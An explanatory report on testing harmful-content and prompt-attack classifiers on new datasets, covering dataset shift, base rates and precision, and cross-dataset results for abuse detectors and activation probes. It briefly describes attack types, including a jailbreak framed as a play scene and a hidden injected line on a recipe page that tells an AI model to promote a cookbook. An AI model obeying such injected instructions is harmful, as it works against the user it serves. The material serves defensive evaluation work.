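# How to validate harmful-content classifiers on new datasets of known attack types

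## What a test on a new dataset is meant to show

A harmful-content classifier is a program that scores texts for harmfulness and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. Social media companies use these classifiers to find abusive posts, and AI companies use them to check the requests people send to language models and the models' answers. To build one, developers collect examples that annotators have labelled harmful or harmless, train the classifier on most of them, and test it on the rest.

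Suppose a team builds a classifier to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, and it correctly labels 99% of the examples held back from training. Another group then publishes a few thousand new jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make an AI model do what its developers trained it to refuse. These are a known attack type because the team's training data already included jailbreaks from other collections. The 99% score is still weak evidence that the classifier will work on the new collection, because the held-back examples came from the same sources as the training examples and share their authors, layout and phrasing. The obvious next step is to run the classifier on the new dataset. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution test, meaning a test on data that differ from the training data in source, form, topic or time. The resulting score can be high or low for several reasons, some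 of which have little to do with detecting jailbreaks.

### From text to flag

A classifier works on numbers, so the text must first be converted into a list of numbers, called features. Older systems used counts of words or short strings of letters. Many newer ones use numbers computed inside a language model, called activations. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, fed each prompt to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and recorded the 4,096 activations from the model's last layer at the end of the user's message. A small classifier that takes activations as input is called an activation probe.

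Fomin's main probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature h by a learned weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

The probe flags any prompt that scores above the default threshold of 0.5. Guard models, which are ready-made language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, also produce a yes-or-no result, but they do the whole classification inside one large network.

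Training adjusts the weights until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. The procedure includes no definition of harm, so if every harmful example in the training data opens with the word "Imagine", training can achieve those scores by putting a large weight on features that respond to that word. A shortcut is a feature like this, which predicts the label in the training datasets but has nothing to do with harm.

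The threshold is set separately from the weights. Raising it produces fewer false alarms and more missed attacks without changing the order of the scores. Like the weights, a sensible threshold has to be based on data, and those data may also differ from the new dataset.

### The main attack types

An attack type is a family of harmful inputs that share a technique or an aim. The simplest is the direct harmful request. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. A jailbreak disguises such a request. For example, the user might ask for a scene in a play where a retired engineer explains to her niece how to do this. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user that is "intended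 to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs".

In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in material that the model will process, such as an email or a web page, and the model may obey it while working for someone else. For example, a recipe page could contain an invisible line telling any AI assistant to recommend the author's cookbook. NIST points out that the victim is often the user. Extraction attacks try to obtain hidden information, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into revealing a password it was told to keep secret. Outside chatbots, the longest-studied type is probably online abuse, including hate speech, which attacks people over their religion, ethnicity or another part of their identity.

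### What can change while the attack type stays the same

Fomin classes two public datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, as harmful requests. A probe trained on many datasets, including AdvBench but not HarmBench, flagged 42.8% of HarmBench's 400 prompts. When Fomin trained a probe with HarmBench included and AdvBench left out, it flagged 90.8% of AdvBench's 520 prompts. A label such as "harmful requests" is therefore a poor guide to how hard a dataset will be. HarmBench may be harder partly because some of its requests come with a passage of context.

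Format varies at least as much within indirect prompt injection. The BIPIA dataset puts its instructions in emails, code and tables. InjecAgent puts them in the output of a tool the model has called, and LLMail-Inject, from a Microsoft challenge, consists of emails with a subject line and a body. Attacks also vary in length. A direct request can be one sentence, whereas some of the jailbreaks in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) start from a harmless topic and drift towards a harmful one over 6 to 34 turns. Datasets can also differ in whether they are multilingual or entirely English, and in whether contestants wrote the attacks by trial and error or a program generated them by filling a few templates with a list of topics.

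*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews studies that trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another. In one study, two kinds of neural network lost more than 30 points of F1 (a measure out of 100 that combines missed items and false alarms) when tested on a different hate-speech dataset. The datasets all came from Twitter, so a change of platform cannot explain the loss. A later study with BERT, a stronger language model, found losses of 2 to 30 points. The size of the loss evidently depends a good deal on which two datasets a researcher pairs.

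The harmless items in a test matter as much as the attacks, though they get less attention. Fomin tested the probe on collections left out of training and found that it wrongly flagged 17.4% of emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, but only 0.4% of Dolly, a set of everyday questions and instructions. A dataset builder can raise or lower this rate by choosing which harmless items to include. The jailbreak collection with the long conversations includes "hard negatives", harmless conversations that share structural features with attacks, such as polite follow-ups and growing complexity. These are useful for training, but *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) warns that deliberately difficult harmless cases in a test may produce more false alarms than ordinary traffic would.

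### Changed inputs and changed labels

Besides the differences in the texts described so far, a new dataset can also use a different rule for deciding which texts count as harmful. A drop in the score looks the same whether the texts or the rule changed.

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder et al., 2012) gives the standard vocabulary. Dataset shift is any difference between training and testing in the joint distribution of an item's features, x, and its label, y. In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x), the chance that a given input carries a given label, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons, where a cat is still labelled a cat. In concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes, as when the same text is harmful under one labelling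 rule and harmless under another. In prior probability shift, P(y), the proportion of harmful items, changes, but P(x|y), the distribution of features among harmful items and among harmless ones, stays the same.

Concept shift is easy to find in this field. Mishra and colleagues drew their prompts from four public sources and noticed that "malicious" means a harmful instruction in AdvBench but a prompt injection in two of the others. An injection that politely asks for a poem is malicious under the second definition but perhaps not under the first. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model, notes that safety datasets often define their categories in incompatible ways, and *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) finds the same inconsistency in definitions of hate speech.

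Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much results can depend on the rule for counting an answer as unsafe. They had 13 open models answer one set of forbidden questions, then scored the same answers by the rules of five published benchmarks. The share of unsafe answers was 97%, 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. The highest figure comes from a rule that counts almost any answer to a forbidden question, and the lowest from one that requires specific harmful details. Part of the spread may come from the judges, the language models that apply each benchmark's rule. But the three middle figures differ by up to 16 points even though they share the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini.

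Datasets can also differ in whether their labels describe the prompt or the model's answer. Mishra and colleagues had seven models answer about 6,000 prompts and compared two labels for each of 41,944 prompt-answer pairs. One was the source dataset's label for whether the prompt was malicious, and the other recorded whether the answer went along with a malicious aim. The two labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs, barely better than chance, mostly because models gave safe answers to prompts labelled malicious. WildGuard, a guard model that read only the prompts, flagged 84% of the pairs with harmful answers, but only 6% of its flags were correct under the answer-based label. It would be unfair to call this a failure of detection, because WildGuard's makers trained it on other definitions.

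If only the inputs have changed, every error is the classifier's, and more varied training data might help. If the labelling rule has changed, a classifier that applies the old rule perfectly will still make errors under the new one, and extra examples labelled under the old rule cannot fix that. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this second case, concept shift, the hardest kind of dataset shift because the learning procedure cannot observe the change. In harmful-content data, it looks fairly common for inputs and rule to change together, because a new dataset tends to have new texts and its own annotation guidelines, although Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought this combination was rare.

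A team can partly separate the two by relabelling a sample of the new dataset under the training rule and scoring the classifier against both sets of labels. The result will be approximate because annotators can disagree. Two annotators for Mishra and colleagues labelled the same 1,050 pairs and agreed on 92.6% of them, but one marked 103 as harmful and the other marked 161.

### Recall, false alarms and precision

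Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and prevalence is the share of harmful items in the data. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores, and it does not depend on the threshold.

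Accuracy, the share of items that the classifier labels correctly, is misleading when harm is rare. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes that a model can reach 99% accuracy without detecting a single positive case. If 0.5% of requests are harmful, a program that flags nothing is 99.5% accurate, which is higher than the team's 99%.

Precision follows from the other quantities:

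precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

Take a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% FPR, and give it 100,000 items.

| Prevalence | Harmful items | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,750 | 48.6% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 450 | 4,975 | 8.3% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Test sets tend to resemble the top rows of the table. In Fomin's benchmark, for example, 47% of the items are malicious. Under the conditions in the bottom row, a moderator would read about twelve flagged items for each harmful one. To make half of the flags correct at 0.5% prevalence, the team would have to cut the FPR from 5% to about 0.45%. The same problem came up early in computer security, where Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications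 for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for a system that looks for rare break-ins.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) shows how far off a team can be if it assumes that precision measured in one setting will hold in another. The paper tests a detector that looks in financial data for sudden price moves caused by economic announcements. On two sets of dates where most or all candidates were real announcements, the detector's precision averaged 95.5%. On a third set, where about a tenth were real, it was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7% from the third set's prevalence, recall and FPR.

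Huang and colleagues conclude that recall and FPR carry over between settings but precision does not, which holds when only prevalence changes. With harmful content, the FPR also changes, as the Enron and Dolly figures show. At 0.5% prevalence and 90% recall, precision is about 2.5% with an FPR of 17.4% and about 53% with an FPR of 0.4%. Estimating precision in real use therefore requires measuring the FPR on the harmless texts that people actually send.

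### How a perfect score can say nothing about harm

A team might pool four datasets of 1,000 items each. One contains harmful requests that all begin "Write a tutorial on", and another contains jailbreaks that all begin "Imagine two characters". The other two are harmless and contain office emails that all begin "Subject:" and quiz questions that all begin "Which". Each dataset is single-class, meaning its items are all harmful or all harmless.

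The team shuffles the 4,000 items, trains on 3,200 and tests on the remaining 800. A classifier that checks only the opening words will label all 800 correctly, with a recall of 100%, an FPR of 0% and an AUC of 1. It has learned to identify each item's source, which determines the label in this pool. A classifier that recognised harm would also label all 800 correctly, so the random split cannot distinguish between the two, even with more items from the same four sources.

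Suppose a fifth dataset contains 500 jailbreaks written as emails and 500 innocent requests such as "Write a tutorial on pruning roses". The classifier that relies on opening words misses every jailbreak and flags every innocent request. If the fifth dataset had instead contained jailbreaks that also began "Imagine two characters", along with new office emails, the same classifier would have scored perfectly again. A new dataset tests for a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it, and publishing a dataset separately under a new name does not guarantee that.

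Real benchmarks have some of this structure. Of the 17 datasets that Fomin used for evaluation, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. Fomin also trained a classifier to predict which dataset an item came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. The harm classifiers could therefore have used an item's source as a shortcut to its label. Whether they did is harder to establish, and Fomin does not claim to have proved it. But the probe's AUC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every source appears in both training and test data, to 0.912 when it was tested on each dataset without having trained on it.

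### Three questions to ask of any such test

A test on a new dataset is meant to show whether the classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones in that data. The AUC measures this, but only if the dataset contains both kinds of item. A dataset of attacks alone can only measure recall, and a program that flags everything would score 100% on it. On Fomin's data, one dedicated injection detector flagged 99.8% of the harmful requests and 82.4% of the harmless prompts. Adding harmless items from an older dataset is a poor fix, because the classifier may then be separating the old source from the new one rather than harmful items from harmless ones.

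A test on a new dataset should show whether the classifier's threshold still works there. The classifier may still rank harmful items above harmless ones even if the threshold no longer separates them. If every harmful item in the new dataset scores between 0.3 and 0.4 and every harmless one scores below 0.2, the AUC is 1, but a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 catches nothing. In a fair test, evaluators fix the threshold beforehand and report recall and FPR at that value. Picking the best threshold after seeing the new labels makes the test easier than real use, where nobody has labels for future requests.

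Evidence that a new dataset resembles what the classifier will meet in use has to come from outside the dataset. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe sample selection bias, where the way people gather examples makes some kinds more likely to be included than others. This bias is common in attack collections because researchers keep the prompts that worked or the ones that contestants sent in. Fomin accepts that results on held-out public datasets may understate or overstate how well a classifier performs on real traffic, depending on how the datasets differ from it. Finding out which requires examining the traffic itself, including the harmless requests in it and how rare the harmful ones are.

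## Eight datasets of online abuse: does similar vocabulary predict transfer?

Many public datasets of online abuse existed years before anyone collected jailbreaks, and some researchers used them to test how well a classifier trained on one dataset would work on the others. In *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection*, Larochelle and Khoury (2020) trained one model on each of eight datasets, tested every model on all eight, and measured how much vocabulary the datasets shared. If shared vocabulary predicted transfer, a team could estimate how well its classifier would work on a new dataset before paying anyone to label it.

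### Eight models, sixty-four tests

Two of the datasets consist of tweets. One contains tweets that matched terms from a hate-speech lexicon, and annotators marked each as hateful, offensive or neither. The other contains tweets that its creators found by searching for slurs and names of minority groups, then marked as racist, sexist or neither. Four more datasets contain, respectively, questions and answers from the site Formspring, insults from an unnamed social network, posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, and comments on news articles. The last two contain comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, one with labels for toxicity and the other with labels for personal attacks.

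Larochelle and Khoury reduced all the labels to two, abusive and not abusive. They used the same recurrent neural network architecture throughout because it was quick to train and only slightly worse than the best models of the time. The table gives recall in per cent, with the training datasets in the rows and the test datasets in the columns.

| Trained on | Offensive tweets | Racist or sexist tweets | Formspring | Insults | Stormfront | Wikipedia toxicity | News comments | Wikipedia attacks |
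|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 98 | 21 | 65 | 67 | 17 | 65 | 14 | 63 |
| Racist or sexist tweets | 53 | 78 | 25 | 11 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Formspring | 63 | 17 | 57 | 68 | 6 | 47 | 12 | 47 |
| Insults | 44 | 10 | 68 | 70 | 10 | 48 | 20 | 53 |
| Stormfront | 15 | 7 | 28 | 24 | 60 | 19 | 24 | 17 |
| Wikipedia toxicity | 93 | 30 | 84 | 86 | 35 | 93 | 49 | 86 |
| News comments | 81 | 25 | 74 | 79 | 37 | 89 | 57 | 76 |
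| Wikipedia attacks | 75 | 15 | 78 | 82 | 11 | 79 | 30 | 77 |

When training and test messages come from the same dataset, recall ranges from 57% to 98%, but it can be much lower on other datasets. The model trained on offensive tweets had 98% recall on its own test set but 14% on news comments, and its precision fell from 98% to 27% on Stormfront. It found only 17% of the hate speech on Stormfront, and the model trained on Stormfront flagged only 15% of the abusive tweets, although both datasets label hate speech. Some models had higher recall on a dataset than the model trained on it. The Wikipedia toxicity model flagged 86% of the insults, compared with 70% for the model trained on insults, though its precision there was lower (51% against 75%).

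Precision is harder to compare across columns because the share of abusive messages differs so much between datasets. The Wikipedia toxicity model had a precision of 95% on the offensive tweets, where 83% of the messages are abusive, and 21% on Formspring, where about 6% are. Yet its false-positive rates, calculated from those figures, were similar, at roughly 24% and 20%.

The models with the highest recall on other datasets were trained on Wikipedia toxicity and news comments. These two datasets are the largest and also cover the most types of abuse, with six each. Larochelle and Khoury credit the variety, but the table cannot separate its effect from that of size. Researchers in the studies that Yin and Zubiaga reviewed also disagree about what makes a good training set. One team credited a larger share of abusive posts. Another found that the datasets with the fewest abusive posts transferred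 best, and credited explicit abuse and less biased sampling.

A table like this shows how well each model transfers to the datasets in it, but it is much weaker evidence about the next dataset. Suppose Stormfront had been published last, and a team had already tested the Wikipedia toxicity model on the six other outside datasets. The model's average recall on those six was 71%, but its recall on Stormfront was only 35%. The table's 56 off-diagonal cells all come from the same eight datasets, so they provide less evidence than 56 independent results would.

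Larochelle and Khoury got their best overall results by merging all eight training sets. The merged model found 74% of the racist and sexist tweets in one of the datasets, whereas no model trained on another single dataset found more than 30%. However, the merged training data included tweets from that dataset. To test transfer, they would have needed to leave it out of training, as Fomin did with datasets of prompts.

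### Measuring shared vocabulary

To compare the datasets, Larochelle and Khoury split each one into its abusive and harmless messages, which gave 16 collections. They then gave every word w a weight in every collection d:

weight(w, d) = (1 + log n) × log(D / D_w)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the collection, D is the number of collections and D_w is the number that contain the word. A word that does not occur in the collection gets a weight of 0. The logarithm of n keeps huge datasets from outweighing small ones, and the second factor removes words that occur in every collection.

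Suppose there are four collections, including one of abuse aimed at people in football and one of abuse aimed at people in politics. Using logarithms to base 10, four of the words might look like this:

| Word | Collections that contain it | Count in football | Count in politics | Weight in football | Weight in politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| idiot | 2 | 10 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
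| referee | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| minister | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.20 |

The similarity of two collections is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights. To get it, multiply the two weights for each word, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists:

cosine = (0.60 × 0.90) / (√(0.60² + 1.20²) × √(0.90² + 1.20²)) ≈ 0.27

The cosine is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no weighted words in common. If the political abuse used "moron" wherever it now uses "idiot", the cosine would fall to 0, because it counts only exact matches. This is a limitation because the neural networks in the study started from word vectors that place words of similar meaning close together.

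Most pairs of real datasets had almost no similarity by this measure. The abusive parts of the two Twitter datasets had a similarity of 0.007, despite the shared platform. For the offensive tweets and Stormfront it was 0.010. Only three pairs scored much higher. The two Wikipedia datasets scored about 0.5 with each other, and each scored between 0.18 and 0.28 with the news comments.

Three pairs make six tests, because either dataset in a pair can supply the training data. In all six, the AUC was comparable to what models achieved on their own datasets. Another 50 of the 64 tests involved pairs with very low similarity, and their AUCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.95. Low similarity was therefore almost useless for predicting how well a classifier would do.

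The good results for the similar pairs come with caveats. All six tests involve the same three datasets, which are also the three largest, so their size may have helped. The training set for Wikipedia toxicity also overlaps with the test set for Wikipedia attacks, which probably inflates one of the six results. A high AUC did not guarantee a usable threshold. The model trained on Wikipedia attacks found only 30% of the abuse in the news comments.

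Larochelle and Khoury also took the 30 most heavily weighted words from each dataset and plotted them by meaning. They hoped to see separate regions of clearly abusive and clearly safe words, but the two were mixed across most of the plot. Words with similar, neutral meanings marked abuse in one dataset and harmless messages in another because each dataset was too limited to show them in both classes. These words are shortcuts, and two datasets can share much of their vocabulary even when their shortcuts predict opposite labels.

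### Why word overlap worked better among tweets

Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *DoDo Learning*, found a much clearer relationship in a more uniform collection. They gathered 28,000 tweets that mentioned public figures in Britain, split equally between male footballers, female footballers, male MPs and female MPs. Annotators labelled each tweet as positive, neutral, critical or abusive. The researchers then fine-tuned a language model on each group's tweets and tested it on the other groups' tweets.

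They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words two collections share by the number that occur in either. In the small example above, football and politics share two of four words, so the index is 0.5. Across the real groups, the index had a correlation of 0.7 with macro-F1 on groups the model had not trained on. Macro-F1 is the average of the model's F1 scores for the four labels. Two other measures of word overlap correlated with it about as strongly.

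The 0.7 is a rough figure because four groups allow only twelve combinations of training and test data. Much of it seems to come from the difference between professions. Tweets to men and women in the same profession share more words than tweets to footballers and politicians do, and models transferred better within a profession. A model trained on both groups of men scored 0.72 on both men and women, while one trained on both groups of footballers scored 0.65 on footballers and 0.58 on politicians.

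The tweets to footballers and politicians also differed in more than vocabulary. Crowdworkers labelled the tweets to footballers but struggled, so the team used trained annotators for the tweets to politicians. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for footballers and 0.67 for politicians. In the test data, 12% to 13% of tweets to politicians were abusive, against 1% to 3% of tweets to footballers. Some of the performance lost when a classifier moves between professions may therefore come from differences in the labels rather than the vocabulary.

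Both studies can be right. Williams and colleagues held the platform, language and written label definitions fixed, so their datasets differed mainly in topic, which word overlap tracks fairly well. Larochelle and Khoury's datasets differed in platform, definition, size and collection method. Nearly all of their pairs also had very low similarity, which left little variation that could have predicted transfer. Word overlap looks useful for ranking candidate datasets that one team collected in one way, but it is a poor guide to a dataset from somewhere else. An alternative that does not depend on exact word matches is to compare a language model's internal activations.

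In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) found a weaker correlation in more varied data. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on hate-speech data in each of 14 languages and tested every model on all 14. The model trained on Urdu scored an F1 of 85 on Hindi, while the one trained on Chinese scored 38 on Arabic. F1 had a correlation of 0.46 with similarity between languages, 0.35 with overlap in the years of collection, and −0.19 with difference in dataset size. Each language has its own dataset, with its own annotators and definition of hate speech, so differences between the datasets could explain part of the apparent effect of language.

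Bokaei and colleagues also read examples that the models got right or wrong, and explicit hate seemed to transfer best. A model trained on Persian recognised a French death threat that included a racial slur, but a model trained on Spanish did poorly on Chinese posts that insulted women through historical allusions. Neither word overlap nor language similarity captures whether abuse is open or veiled.

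### Errors and disagreements about labels

Merging labels can cause part of the loss in a cross-dataset table. In the original version of the offensive tweets, about 7% of the abusive tweets are hateful and the rest are merely offensive. If the Stormfront model had flagged every hateful tweet and nothing else, its recall would have been about 7%, lower than the 15% it got. Larochelle and Khoury took the poor transfer between these datasets as a sign that definitions of hate speech vary. The 15% is weak evidence for that, because most of the tweets the model missed were not hate speech.

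The tests on Stormfront itself are more informative. Its annotators counted a message as hateful only if it was a deliberate attack on a specific group, motivated by the group's identity, so an offhand slur with no intent to attack counted as harmless. The seven models trained on other datasets averaged about 33% precision and 17% recall there. Larochelle and Khoury trace the low precision to casual slurs, which the models flagged and the annotators had let pass. These false alarms largely reflect a different definition, and moderators on most platforms might well want such posts flagged. Recall was low because many of the hateful posts use racist imagery, such as attacking people for having "African blood", instead of familiar slurs. Missing those posts is an error under almost any definition of hate speech. *xList-Hate* (2026) still includes the forum's data among its datasets for training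 on one source and testing on others.

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, show how an overall score can conceal this kind of mismatch. They trained BERT on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity and tested it on tweets from two other datasets. The overall macro-F1 was 0.90, but it ranged from 0.99 on tweets about one topic, which consisted mainly of swear words, to 0.80 on another. The differences between types of abuse were larger. The classifier flagged 94% of the tweets labelled abusive, 62% of the hateful ones, 35% of the racist ones and 26% of the sexist ones. The overall score stayed high because abusive tweets made up 72% of the harmful test items. With equal numbers of each type, recall would have been about 54%.

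It is hard to say how many of the missed sexist tweets are errors, because the two datasets were labelled under different rules. Wikipedia's annotators looked for comments likely to make someone leave a discussion. The Twitter rule also covers tweets that misrepresent a minority or defend sexism, however politely. A calm tweet arguing that women should not commentate on football could be sexist under the Twitter rule and acceptable under the Wikipedia one, so a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments that let it through would be consistent with its training labels. A tweet calling a commentator a sexist slur would break both rules, so missing it would clearly be an error.

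Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko showed that some of the loss came from the texts. More than half of the Wikipedia comments were about topics such as editing, deleting and linking articles, and almost all of these were harmless. When they trained a classifier on such comments alone, it flagged many ordinary tweets as toxic, apparently because the tweets did not resemble talk about editing. Removing the harmless comments on these topics from the full training set raised recall on sexist tweets from 26% to 30% and on racist tweets from 35% to 40%, and slightly reduced false alarms. These gains are small, which suggests that most of the gap has other causes, including the difference in definitions and the scarcity of sexist and racist examples in the training data. Tripling a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments of the same kind did not change the average accuracies.

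Disagreement over labels can also produce apparent false alarms. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes tests on implicit hate datasets in which openly abusive messages are labeled negative. If a general abuse detector flags one of these messages, the result counts as a false positive, so the paper treats recall as more meaningful than F1 in these tests.

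### Written policies for guard models

For guard models, the definition of harm is often a written policy, which developers may want to replace with their own. A guard model overfits its policy if it keeps applying the rules it learned after someone gives it different ones. A classifier faces the same problem when the labelling rule changes between datasets, but a guard model receives the new rule in writing and could in principle follow it.

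*DynaGuard* (2025) offers some evidence that guard models often fail to adapt to new rules. LlamaGuard3, a Meta guard model that is supposed to handle user-defined harms, had an F1 of only 13.1% on a test set of custom rules. The test set also contains jailbreaks and violations that unfold over several turns, so overfitting to the training policies is only one possible reason for the low score. A cleaner test would keep the conversations fixed, change only the rule, and check whether the model's answers change. The paper's own guard model, trained on a large variety of rules, outperformed GPT-4o-mini on a test that included rules outside its training set, which suggests that training on varied policies helps.

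Using the same category names does not remove the problem. *PolyGuard*, a benchmark based on safety guidelines from eight fields, including finance and law, points out that the same risk category can have different implications in different fields. A guard model that has learned what "fraud" means in general conversation may need a different definition at a bank.

### Stronger models and recent datasets

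The models in these older studies were weak by current standards, so stronger models may have reduced the problem. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) tested all six transfers among the English hate-speech datasets Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain. Davidson is the collection of offensive tweets from Larochelle and Khoury's study. BERT classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.70, with a mean of 0.67. Llama-3-8B, given instructions and two example posts but not trained on any of the three datasets, averaged 0.87.

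This comparison helps to separate BERT's errors from disagreements between the datasets' definitions. If the definitions had little in common, a general-purpose model with no access to the datasets' labels could hardly rank the posts so well. Most of BERT's shortfall therefore probably comes from what it learned from its training dataset. However, Llama may have seen these public datasets during its own training. Shubeli and colleagues checked for this with OLMo-7B, whose training data are public. OLMo did about as well as Llama on the three datasets. On a fourth, its AUC was still 0.87 after they removed texts that appeared in its training data.

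Definitions still mattered once the models had to make a yes-or-no decision. Among the HateXplain posts that Llama labelled with high confidence, 35% of its labels disagreed with the human labels, and in 99% of those disagreements Llama's label was hateful and the dataset's was not. So Llama ranked the posts well, but its cutoff for hateful was lower than the dataset's.

What counts as hateful also depends on how researchers prepare the data. HateXplain has three labels: hateful, offensive and normal. Shubeli and colleagues dropped the posts that most annotators had called offensive, which left a test set that was 41% hateful. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counted offensive posts as hateful, and its test set was 59% hateful. Two papers that report transfer to HateXplain may therefore have measured different things. Both percentages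 are also far higher than the share of randomly collected tweets that are abusive, which an estimate cited by Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko puts at 0.1% to 3%.

Two test sets from the same dataset can give quite different results. Shubeli and colleagues adapted their BERT classifiers to HatEval with Llama's labels and 2,000 human labels from the HatEval training data. Both classifiers had an AUC of 0.87 on a random test set from the same data, but their AUCs were 0.66 and 0.68 on HatEval's official test set. Tweets with certain hashtags and terms are hateful at different rates in the official training and test sets, so a classifier that had learned the training set's rates would do badly on the official test.

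High scores on several datasets need the same scrutiny. *PersonaHate* (2026) presents a synthetic training set and reports relatively stable results across four test sets. One model trained on this set had an F1 of 89.8% on HateBenchSet and 70.9% on HateXplain. Like the training set, HateBenchSet consists of text generated by language models, whereas people wrote the posts in HateXplain. The 19-point gap could be due to this difference, the datasets' different label schemes, or both.

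Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported even better results in *LLMs and Finetuning*. On each of nine datasets, the best classifier trained on a different dataset had an F1 of at least 0.95. But before training the classifiers, they had fine-tuned some of the underlying language models on 1,000 examples from each of the nine datasets, so none of the test datasets was new to those models. They also suspected that some of the datasets were in the original language models' pretraining data. Reviewers found the scores implausibly high, and the researchers tried to reproduce their results within three months but couldn't, because the models and software had changed.

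## Leaving out one dataset at a time across 18 prompt datasets

Larochelle and Khoury's merged classifier was trained on every source it was tested on. Fomin instead left each of 18 datasets of language model prompts out of training in turn. AUC on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 to 0.912, but results varied widely between datasets, even those of the same attack type.

### The benchmark and the procedure

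The benchmark contains 105,034 prompts, 47% of them harmful. AdvBench and HarmBench consist of direct harmful requests. WildJailbreak and Yanismiraoui contain jailbreaks, and BIPIA, InjecAgent and LLMail-Inject contain indirect prompt injections. Mosscap consists of attempts to extract a password. Jayavibhav, Qualifire, SafeGuard and Deepset mix several kinds of attack with harmless prompts, and five more datasets contain only harmless prompts. To keep the computation manageable, Fomin took at most about 10,000 prompts from most datasets, but 15,000 from BIPIA to cover its emails, code and tables.

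The remaining dataset, Gandalf, has only 114 prompts. It has the same goal as Mosscap and uses the same system prompt, which tells a model to guard a password. Fomin merged the two, leaving 17 datasets to hold out. If Gandalf had stayed in the training data while Mosscap was held out, Mosscap would not have been a new source.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing, or LODO, works like this:

1. Choose one dataset and set aside all its prompts.
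2. Train a new classifier on all the other datasets.
3. Score every prompt in the chosen dataset and flag those that score above 0.5.
4. Record the result for that dataset.
5. Repeat until every dataset has been the test set once.

As a formula, for datasets D₁ to D_K:

LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and the metric can be recall, the false-positive rate, accuracy or AUC. A team would probably deploy none of the 17 resulting classifiers, because it would train its final one on all the data. LODO therefore tests a way of building classifiers rather than one finished classifier. Each round takes minutes with logistic regression, but 17 rounds of fine-tuning a large model could take too much compute.

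Researchers who study how models handle new kinds of data were using this method before it was applied to prompts. They call it leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, and Fomin credits Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and the WILDS benchmark, both from 2021. Fomin's contribution was to treat each prompt dataset as a domain and measure how much ordinary tests overstate performance.

### How much the ordinary tests overstate

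Fomin also ran five-fold cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn. This gave the AUC of 0.996 on Llama-3.1-8B, which is 8.4 points (hundredths of AUC) above the LODO result. The gap was 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B. All four models had a cross-validation AUC above 0.99, so one could not tell from cross-validation that the two Qwen probes would do so much worse on new datasets. The LODO figures may be slightly too high, because Fomin chose which layer to read in the other three models by their LODO accuracy.

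Six of the datasets have an official test set, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on each with and without that dataset's examples in the training data.

| Dataset | Share harmful | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy under LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
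| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
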